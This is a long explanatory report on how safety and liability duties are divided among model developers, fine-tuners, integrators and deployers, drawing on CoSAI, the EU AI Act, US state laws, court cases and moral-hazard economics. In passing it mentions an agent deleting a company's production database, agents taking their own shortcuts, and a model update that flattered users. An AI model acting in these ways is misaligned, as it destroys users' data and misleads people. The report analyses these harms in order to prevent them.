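| Retest after fine-tuning | The customer, through its general duty to evaluate outputs | Names parties for fine-tuning but requires no retest |
| Watch outcomes | The developer watches for rule-breaking; the customer evaluates outputs | Requires records of what agents do; nobody has to follow up harm to people |
| Stop the product | The developer can suspend access | The deployer, using controls that the integrator builds |
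| Warn other customers | No general duty to pass on a fault that one customer finds | The model developer publishes vulnerabilities |

CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the integrator responsible for carrying it out. If the integrator fine-tunes an OpenAI model on its own transcripts, OpenAI seems to answer for the effects of data it didn't choose. However, CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes companies that significantly modify a model for distribution, so a separate fine-tuner might answer for its own work. That reading makes more sense, but a fine-tuner in a dispute might prefer the other one. CoSAI does require companies to test the emergency stop controls of highly autonomous agents every month or after each deployment, and a similarly specific line on fine-tuning would be easy to add.

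CoSAI requires records of agents' activity, including the tools they used, attempts to cross a boundary, and human interventions. These records would help reconstruct an incident like the PocketOS deletion, but they can't show that a patient took methotrexate every day. CoSAI expects users to report anomalies but doesn't specify which company must collect reports from different clinics and look for a pattern.

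Its answer on stopping a product is the strongest of the four. It requires every autonomous agent to allow immediate human intervention. The integrator builds the mechanism, and the deployer decides when to use it and trains its staff. A sample table lists five levels of response, from an automatic correction to an emergency shutdown. After a safety violation, an incident commander has 10 seconds to halt the agent. That limit might have been too long for PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds.

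CoSAI's duty to publish vulnerabilities would help if the clinic's integrator discovered a new jailbreak and the developer confirmed it. A model's tendency to confuse "daily" and "weekly" may not count as a vulnerability, because no attack is involved. Anthropic gives customers an address for reporting inaccurate or harmful outputs, but its policy doesn't promise to tell other customers about those outputs.

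The alliance's role descriptions don't clearly assign these four duties either. They make application providers accountable for controls on their own products, and customers responsible for controls within their own organisations. Warning another company's customers fits neither description well, so it would need a separate control with a named owner.

### Security is only part of the problem

CoSAI limits its scope to security and excludes much of what alignment testing covers, including safety, bias detection, hallucinations and harmful content. Yet its tables include "model safety" and "application safety systems", and it expects model developers to test for bias. A hospital manager who reads only the tables could easily think they cover dangerous medical errors.

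The AI Controls Matrix also grew out of cloud security and classifies its controls by the threats they address. That works well for the leaking chatbot, where someone is trying to steal data. In the methotrexate case there is no attacker, and the model has written the wrong word. A company could protect the assistant thoroughly against attack without checking whether it copies doses correctly.

Security controls still help with some alignment problems. An agent that can't reach a production key can't misuse it, whether an attacker has tricked the agent or it is taking a shortcut of its own. But somebody also has to test whether the agent looks for such shortcuts, because it may do so even if its security record is clean and the database is well protected.

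### One accountable party

The best argument for the one-party principle is that it makes inaction harder to excuse. If the integrator alone is accountable for reviewing doctors' corrections, the clinics know whom to call when the corrections go unreviewed. When a row is marked "both", as some are in the carmakers' cybersecurity template, each company can wait for the other to act.

CoSAI doesn't follow its own principle consistently. For a company that runs a model on rented infrastructure, its summary table marks all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". For the most autonomous agents, the companies that supply the agent platform and the application share accountability for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI advises deployers of fully autonomous agents to add contract clauses on who is accountable for the agent's decisions.

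The principle can also fail when two activities overlap. CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for content filtering and moderation, and the integrator accountable for application safety systems. The Kumma bear's sexual conversations fall under both, so OpenAI, the developer, and FoloToy, the integrator, could each have pointed to the row that makes the other accountable.

Naming one party for each change also doesn't cover faults that appear only when two changes are combined, such as a newly fine-tuned model and a new pharmacy connection. CoSAI sometimes applies its principle to components instead of activities, which makes a test of two components together easy to forget because it belongs to neither one.

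The companies can keep a single accountable party if they treat the joint test as a separate activity, with the integrator accountable for it. The fine-tuner would have to supply the new model early and help explain any failures, and the clinic would have to supply realistic cases. The contracts need to require these contributions too, because otherwise the integrator would be accountable for a test that the fine-tuner could prevent.

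CoSAI's implementation plan calls for companies to add responsibility tables to their suppliers' contracts within a few months. It leaves the penalties for failure to those contracts and the law. A small integrator is unlikely to get a model developer to sign such a table. Anthropic helped write a CoSAI framework that makes model developers accountable for the safety of their models, but it still sells Claude "as is". The framework and Anthropic's terms don't strictly conflict, since CoSAI notes that the framework may not represent the views of all its members, but only the terms bind Anthropic's customers.

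### Independent proof

A responsibility table is also of limited use if customers can't check whether their suppliers have done the work. In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang proposes borrowing the SOC 2 report from cloud computing. For this report, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time.

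Wang wants a similar report from each layer of the AI supply chain. Model developers would report their controls over how they build and release models, and companies that build products on those models would document their prompts, filters and integrations. Wang also separates the business that uses a product from the team that sets it up, because developers in a hurry can make important changes that nobody reviews. In a clinic, a technician might do this setup by connecting the assistant to the patient records.

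Developers already supply part of this evidence. Anthropic offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitled customers to request a copy of its latest independent security audit once a year. A broader report on model development would save each customer from sending its own questionnaire and give small integrators evidence they could not negotiate for on their own.

However, an audit of controls mainly shows whether a company follows its procedures. An auditor might have confirmed that OpenAI ran all its usual tests on the GPT-4o update, but the problem was that none of them measured flattery. Attestation for AI would have to cover whether the tests were suitable as well as whether the company ran them. It would also have to state which model version and settings the results apply to, because a report covering a year may describe several models.

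Separate reports on the developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator also wouldn't amount to a report on the assistant. Somebody would have to compare the reports and check that each supplier's assumptions hold in the finished product, as a carmaker does with a chip. The integrator is the obvious company to do this, and its auditor could check that it had done so.

As a first step towards a public record, the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies submit a completed questionnaire, based on the AI Controls Matrix, to its registry. Companies assess themselves at this first level, so customers get answers to a standard set of questions but no independent check of those answers. The alliance says a certification for AI is upcoming.

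Large companies have shown interest in these frameworks, but interest is weaker evidence than adoption. CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among its framework's contributors, and Google and Amazon employees reviewed it. Stronger evidence would be a developer's standard contract that included one of the tables, or a buyer that rejected a product because its supplier couldn't produce the evidence the table requires.

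## What the law requires of each company

A small integrator has little chance of negotiating for test results or advance warnings from a developer with thousands of customers, but a legislature can require the developer to supply them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest. US states have passed narrower laws aimed at the largest developers, and courts have begun to apply much older rules on negligence and defective products.

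### Roles under the AI Act

Under the Act, the model developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model. The integrator is the provider of an AI system, and the clinic is the system's deployer. Fine-tuners and model hosts have no category of their own, so their duties depend on whether they fit one of the others.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model developer to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. The developer must also record how it tested the model and what it found, but it only has to share that record with regulators, when they request it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information for integrators covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements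 and data. An integrator could therefore learn that a model struggles with numbers without seeing the tests that revealed it.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide either document if they publish the weights and certain other information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

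Article 55 comes closest to giving a model developer all three safety duties, but it concerns risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Confusing "daily" with "weekly" in a medical note probably does not pose such a risk. If a patient died because of the error, the developer might have to report a serious incident, but only if it learned of the death.

Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, test and document it, complete a conformity assessment before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. They must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must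 tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

That rule requires the clinic to report harm to its integrator, but the Act does not require the integrator to pass the report on to the model's developer.

All of this depends on whether the system is high-risk. An assistant that only records what the doctor said probably isn't. One that also suggested doses would probably need an outside assessment under EU medical device law, and the Act would then treat it as high-risk. For systems that are not high-risk, the Act mostly requires transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

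### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or another company in the chain takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a hospital starts using the assistant's summaries to decide which emergency patients to see first, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The hospital must then assess, document and monitor the system, even though it has not changed the code.

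The integrator stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the hospital. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

However, the integrator owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exception is reasonable, since a supplier should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But any cautious integrator will include this prohibition in its standard terms, and a hospital whose staff overlook it will have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

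### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

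This is the Act's closest equivalent to the carmakers' interface agreement, but it covers less. Only the provider receives help, and the companies don't have to list who performs each safety activity.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies several chains that the rule fits badly. An integrator that buys a model through a cloud host has a contract with the host, but may have none with the developer, which knows how it built the model. An agent may also use outside websites while it works. If the assistant looked up drug interactions on a public website, the site's owner might not know that it was supplying a high-risk system, and would be unlikely to sign a written agreement. The site would not clearly be exempt either, because being free to use is different from having an open-source licence.

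The Act also doesn't specify how much information suppliers must provide. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk customers, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. He wants official guidance based on principles and worked examples. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

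Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty, but the problem with cloud hosts follows from the wording of the Article. A host could solve much of this problem by obtaining each developer's documentation once and giving it to every customer that builds a high-risk product.

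### The one-third test for fine-tuners

A fine-tuner takes on a model developer's duties only if it changes the original model significantly. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes a significant change when the fine-tuning takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the original model has eight billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The fine-tuner trains the model three times on 100,000 consultation transcripts of 2,000 tokens each.

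| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The Commission's threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 600 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning uses about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the fine-tuner would have to train on its transcripts 25,000 times. But fine-tuning on this scale can weaken a model's refusals or change how it answers safety questions.

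If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The fine-tuning in the example would take less than a thousandth of even the lower figure.

The compute test is only a presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), regulators should decide case by case whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification might make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests without changing any of these. The Commission also expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and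 only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Lowering the threshold would not by itself get more models retested. A fine-tuner that crosses it generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. The Commission chose this approach so that most companies could build on existing models without an excessive burden, and it would make little sense for a fine-tuner to document training it never saw. A fine-tuner can test the model it produces, but for ordinary models the law does not clearly require this, whether or not the fine-tuner crosses the threshold.

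An integrator can acquire a model developer's duties without fine-tuning the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developer keeps those duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, an integrator that builds the model into a product for European clinics may have to take on those duties, so it should check the licence for that exclusion first.

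### What applies now

The EU's rules for model developers already apply, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems, including all of Article 25. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| Rule | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, and extra duties for systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55) | Model developers | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
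| Most transparency rules (Article 50) | System providers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring or emergency triage | System providers, deployers and their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | System providers, deployers and their suppliers | From 2 August 2028 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers only the chapter of the Act that contains these high-risk duties. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is in a different chapter, so it is not postponed. But the deadline applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it is unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

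Some products will be exempt for longer. A company that sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. It should count, because a new model can change the product's behaviour more than any redesign of the interface.

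A new European Union rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Responsibility depends on a company's role. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. It must also correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make such material. Legislators could write similar rules for other harms, such as sexual conversations in a children's toy.

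Different regulators supervise different parts of the chain. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems made by companies in the same corporate group as the model's developer. If the companies are unrelated, as in the clinic's case, a national authority usually supervises the integrator and the clinic. After a wrong dose, one regulator could question the developer while another questioned the integrator, and they would have to share their findings to learn how the two companies' work fitted together.

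The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets integrators, the companies that build systems on a model, report its developer for breaking Articles 53 to 55. An integrator that gets no usable documentation can now complain to a regulator that can fine the developer. However, the integrator has to identify itself, and it may hesitate to accuse a company that can cut off its access to the model. A clinic that only uses the system cannot complain through this channel.

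### Compensation for injured people

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate injured patients. Compensation falls under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. The revised version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

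If the assistant's wrong note leads to a patient's injury, the patient can sue the integrator as the manufacturer of the finished product. The patient can also sue the maker of a component whose defect made the whole product defective. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services, so the original model and the fine-tuned version could both qualify. Courts have not yet decided how this applies to a model that runs on its developer's servers.

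A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The developer could escape liability by showing that the model copied doses correctly until the integrator added a badly written prompt. Records of how the product behaved with and without the prompt would therefore help determine who is liable and how to fix the product.

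A court can order companies to disclose evidence relevant to the patient's claim, and it can presume that a product was defective if they refuse. It can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. The doctor's failure to read the note does not reduce what the manufacturers owe the patient, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the injury does not lower their liability.

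Contracts cannot change what a company owes the injured person under the directive. If Anthropic were liable for a defect in Claude, a contract that sold the model "as is" or capped Anthropic's liability at a year's fees would not reduce what it owed the patient. Those terms can still limit claims between the companies. An integrator that paid a patient €500,000 and asked the developer for half might be limited by its contract to the $30,000 it had spent on the model.

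Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale if the defects come from updates they control or from their failure to supply updates needed for safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective.

The directive leaves some harm uncovered. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in PocketOS's position would get nothing under it for a deleted database. The clinic usually isn't a manufacturer, and its liability depends on national medical negligence rules. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so an integrator that builds a commercial product on such a model may have to pay all the compensation itself.

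### State laws in the United States

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and all three are aimed at developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers.

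New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a developer shares the results, these audits could give integrators better evidence than the developer's own account.

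These laws are meant for disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer would almost certainly not have to report the methotrexate error, even if it killed the patient. The laws also don't require a developer to tell an integrator when a model's behaviour changes, and they impose no duties on the integrator, the clinic or an ordinary fine-tuner.

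Other state laws apply to some of these companies. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. But most products, such as medical notes assistants and coding agents, are not companion chatbots, so their makers are still subject only to general rules on negligence, consumer protection and their own industries.

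Under a second California law, AB 316, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. If PocketOS's customers sued in California, neither Cursor nor PocketOS could defend itself by blaming a "rogue" agent, but each could still argue that another company was more at fault.

AB 316 doesn't specify how a court should divide that fault. Srinivasan (2026) sets out options for cases where several developers' agents work together without a person directing them. A legislature could make each developer liable for the whole harm, divide the harm in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the agent in charge is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. The first option is safest for the victim. The third is easier to apply when nobody can determine which agent caused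 the mistake, but it may punish a company for a defect in an agent it did not build.

### Who has answered in court

The early cases concern companies at different positions in the chain. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given a passenger. Blycha and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger had dealt with the airline, which was the deployer, so the tribunal did not need to find out who had built the chatbot.

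In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court ruled in July 2024 that Workday, which sells software to screen job applicants, could be sued as an agent of the employers that used it. Workday did not make the final hiring decisions. The court allowed the claim to continue but did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued both the developer of Character.AI and Google, a company further up the supply chain. Her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the app, had died by suicide in 2024. Character Technologies' founders had developed language models at Google before they left to start the company. Google denied that it had designed or managed the app.

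In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including one against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI, and Conway found this enough for the claim to continue. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that she was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the companies could not use free speech to end the case early.

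In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided how much responsibility Google had. They did not publish the terms. The ruling shows that a supplier of AI technology may have to defend a lawsuit by an injured user's family even when another company ran the product. It is less useful to plaintiffs suing a developer that only sells access through an API, because Garcia's claim relied on Google's alleged part in the integration.

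Hilbert believes existing law can handle most such cases if courts trace the decisions each company made. The developer would be responsible mainly for the model's general tendencies and known failure modes, and the deployer for its instructions to the model, its safeguards and its choice of audience. This division fits the Kumma case, since FoloToy chose to give the model to children. But Hilbert acknowledges that the law has not settled how to divide liability when many companies build one system.

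A newer case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is unlikely to settle that, because it concerns a developer's duties to the public over its own testing, not how it shares duties with its customers. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state's complaint of 16 November 2026 alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

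### Which companies should the law bind?

BSA, a trade association of software companies, wants lawmakers to match each company's duties to its role. In BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, developers are responsible for what they know about a model's design and training. Integrators usually know what they changed, and deployers are generally best placed to oversee the system, review its outputs and receive complaints. BSA compares this division of duties to privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their behalf.

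The principle would spare a model developer from guessing how every clinic will use its model. It also supports requiring fine-tuners to retest their work, since they know what they changed. But what a company knows depends partly on what it chooses to find out. OpenAI, for example, did not ask PIRG what it planned to build. If duties covered only what companies already knew, a developer could reduce its duties by asking its customers fewer questions. BSA's paper also describes each role separately and doesn't make anyone responsible for testing the finished combination.

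*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that in regulated industries such as banking, regulators should have authority over developers, integrators and those who adapt models, while the firm that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. The law usually holds that firm responsible and assumes that it understands and controls its tools, but with an autonomous agent, other companies have much of that knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI to such firms, helped fund the research, although the proposal would mean more regulation for companies like it.

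Fine-tuners and integrators are harder to regulate than model developers because there are so many of them, and a small company may have nobody to handle the paperwork. This is a good reason to spare them some of a model developer's duties, but a weaker reason to exempt them entirely, since a company that can afford to fine-tune a model can usually afford to run a fixed set of tests before and after doing so. A legislature could limit the testing duty to products used in areas such as medicine, credit and childcare, and require developers to supply the documentation that the tests need.

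Others think the larger gap is at the top of the chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. Some existing US law supports this concern. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

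The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But if an integrator has added tools and instructions to a model, both the integrator and the model's developer could count as its creator. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes another dispute over whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

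Two proposals in Congress would set different standards for developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under Trahan's bill, a victim would not have to prove what a developer should have tested, which is difficult for anyone outside the company. But if an integrator's untested change caused the harm, the developer would need some way to recover its costs from the integrator, because it could not have checked the change itself.

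## Why each company may leave safety work to the others

A company deciding whether to run a safety test compares the cost of the test with its own share of the loss it might prevent. If other companies or the patient would bear most of that loss, the company may skip the test even when the total loss it might prevent far exceeds its cost. How a contract or court divides a loss therefore affects whether anyone works to prevent it.

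### One check that nobody runs

Suppose the note-taking assistant has a fault with probability 0.2, and the fault costs 100 if nobody catches it. Either the integrator or the clinic can run a check that costs 10 and catches the fault with probability 0.8.

If a model has a 0.2 chance of a fault, an uncaught fault costs 100, and a check catches a fault with probability 0.8, then one check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. It leaves a 0.04 chance of an uncaught fault, so a second, independent check saves only 0.04 × 0.8 × 100 = 3.2. Exactly one check is therefore the cheapest arrangement when a check costs between 3.2 and 16.

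If the two companies split any loss equally, a check saves the company that runs it only 8. These are the expected costs, including the checks:

| Who checks | Integrator's cost | Clinic's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The integrator | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Both | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.8 |

The integrator and the clinic are each better off not checking, whatever the other does. So neither checks, even though splitting the cost of one check equally would lower their costs from 10 to 7.

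The check costs 10 and saves 16, so a company will run it only if it bears more than 62.5% of the loss. Neither company will run it if they split the loss 60–40, but with a 70–30 split, the company bearing 70% will. The clinic will also run it if it bears the whole loss. This is a good argument for naming one accountable party, as CoSAI recommends.

If both companies had to pay the full 100, each would have a reason to check only if the other didn't. If they couldn't coordinate and had to guess what the other would do, each would check about 47% of the time in equilibrium. Neither would check in 28% of cases, and both would check in 22%.

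### Two faults, each visible to one company

Now suppose there are two independent faults, each with the same probability and cost as before. When the connection to the patient records is slow, the assistant reads an old medication list, and only the integrator can discover this. The microphone in one consulting room cuts off the ends of sentences, and only the clinic can discover that. Both checks are worth running, and together they reduce the total expected cost from 40 to 28.

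If the clinic bears every loss, it checks its microphones. But the integrator skips its own check, which would cost it 10 and save it nothing, so the total stays at 34.

The clinic could pay the integrator 12 to check the medication list. The integrator would make a profit of 2 and the clinic would be better off by 4. But if the clinic can't tell whether the integrator ran the check, the integrator can keep the 12 and do nothing. If the clinic expects this, it won't pay, and the check won't happen even though it would benefit both companies.

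The clinic can't learn much about whether the integrator did the check by waiting to see if something goes wrong. The chance that the fault causes no loss is 96% with the check and 80% without it. If the clinic initially thought there was a 50% chance that the integrator had checked, a period without loss would raise that estimate only to about 55%.

Evidence that the work was done solves this problem. The check is worth 6 more than it costs, so the clinic could spend anything less than 6 on hiring an auditor or inspecting the test records itself and still come out ahead. A responsibility table has the same weakness as the payment, because the integrator risks little by skipping work that nobody can verify.

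The contract could instead charge the integrator when its own fault causes harm. A charge of more than 62.5 would make the check worthwhile for the integrator, but the companies would have to establish which fault caused the harm. If the contract capped liability below that amount, for example at a year's fees, it would remove the incentive.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the legal scholar Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accidents to foundation model supply chains. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them free of liability encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. In the book's example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error cannot.

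### Moral hazard in teams

Economists call this moral hazard. People take less care when others bear part of the loss and can't see how much care they took. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed how moral hazard affects groups whose members produce something together.

Border (2004) sets out the proof in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*. Each member *i* chooses an effort *aᵢ*, which costs that member *vᵢ(aᵢ)*. The team's output *x* depends on everyone's effort, but the members can observe only the total. A sharing rule pays each member *sᵢ(x)*, and the payments must add up to *x*, a condition called budget balance.

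Effort is efficient when a little more of it would produce exactly as much as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But each member considers only its own share of the extra output, and chooses its effort so that:

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations hold only if *sᵢ′(x)* = 1, so every member must receive the whole of each extra unit of output. In a team of two, the rule would have to pay out 2 for each extra 1 produced, which budget balance rules out. Border notes that this short proof works only for smooth sharing rules, then proves the result for all sharing rules. Because nobody knows who shirked, a fall in output has to reduce every member's pay by enough to deter that member from shirking. Those cuts would add up to more than the lost output.

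The same is true of losses from the assistant's two faults. Each company will check only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss, and two such shares add up to 125%. So if the companies can observe only the total loss, no way of dividing it will make both check.

One solution is to break the budget, meaning that payments to the team's members no longer have to add up to the value of its output. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, and the team gives up the rest. Holmstrom had a principal from outside the team run such a scheme. A regulator could do something similar with fines. If the clinic and the integrator each had to pay 70 for every loss of 100, both would check. The injured patients would receive 100 and the regulator would keep the other 40.

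*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that the solution does not generally work when the members dislike risk. A small integrator might leave the market if it could go bankrupt over a fault that only the clinic could find.

The other solution is better information, and Holmstrom's article also analyses which kinds of monitoring are worth having. If the companies can tell whether a wrong note came from the old medication list or the microphone, each can pay for its own fault. Both then have a reason to check, without anyone having to pay more than the loss. Logs that help engineers repair the product can therefore also give the companies more reason to prevent faults.

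Sharing some duties may still make sense. Workers with several tasks may neglect the ones that are hard to measure. In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) found that joint accountability can work better when this problem is severe, and that sharing poorly measured tasks among several people is sometimes best. Testing the whole assistant is hard to measure because a clinic can count the test cases more easily than it can judge whether they were the right ones. Corts studied employees, not separate companies, but his result is a reason not to apply the one-party principle automatically to every task.

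### How a safety rule can lower safety

A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study which company such a rule should target.

The game has a regulator, a "generalist" that develops a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", such as a fine-tuner or integrator, that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how much to invest, and the specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

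In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, of which the developer receives the fraction δ. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of investment for each company:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

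The squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. Without regulation, the developer invests δr/(2c₀) and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). If the companies share revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, each adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5.

The formulas give these results under different rules:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
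|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than it was without the rule, even though it was already above 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must reach the floor to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist makes up the difference because a tiny profit is better than none. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's work to a base camp, which the developer can pitch lower on the mountain because the specialist has to climb to the required height anyway.

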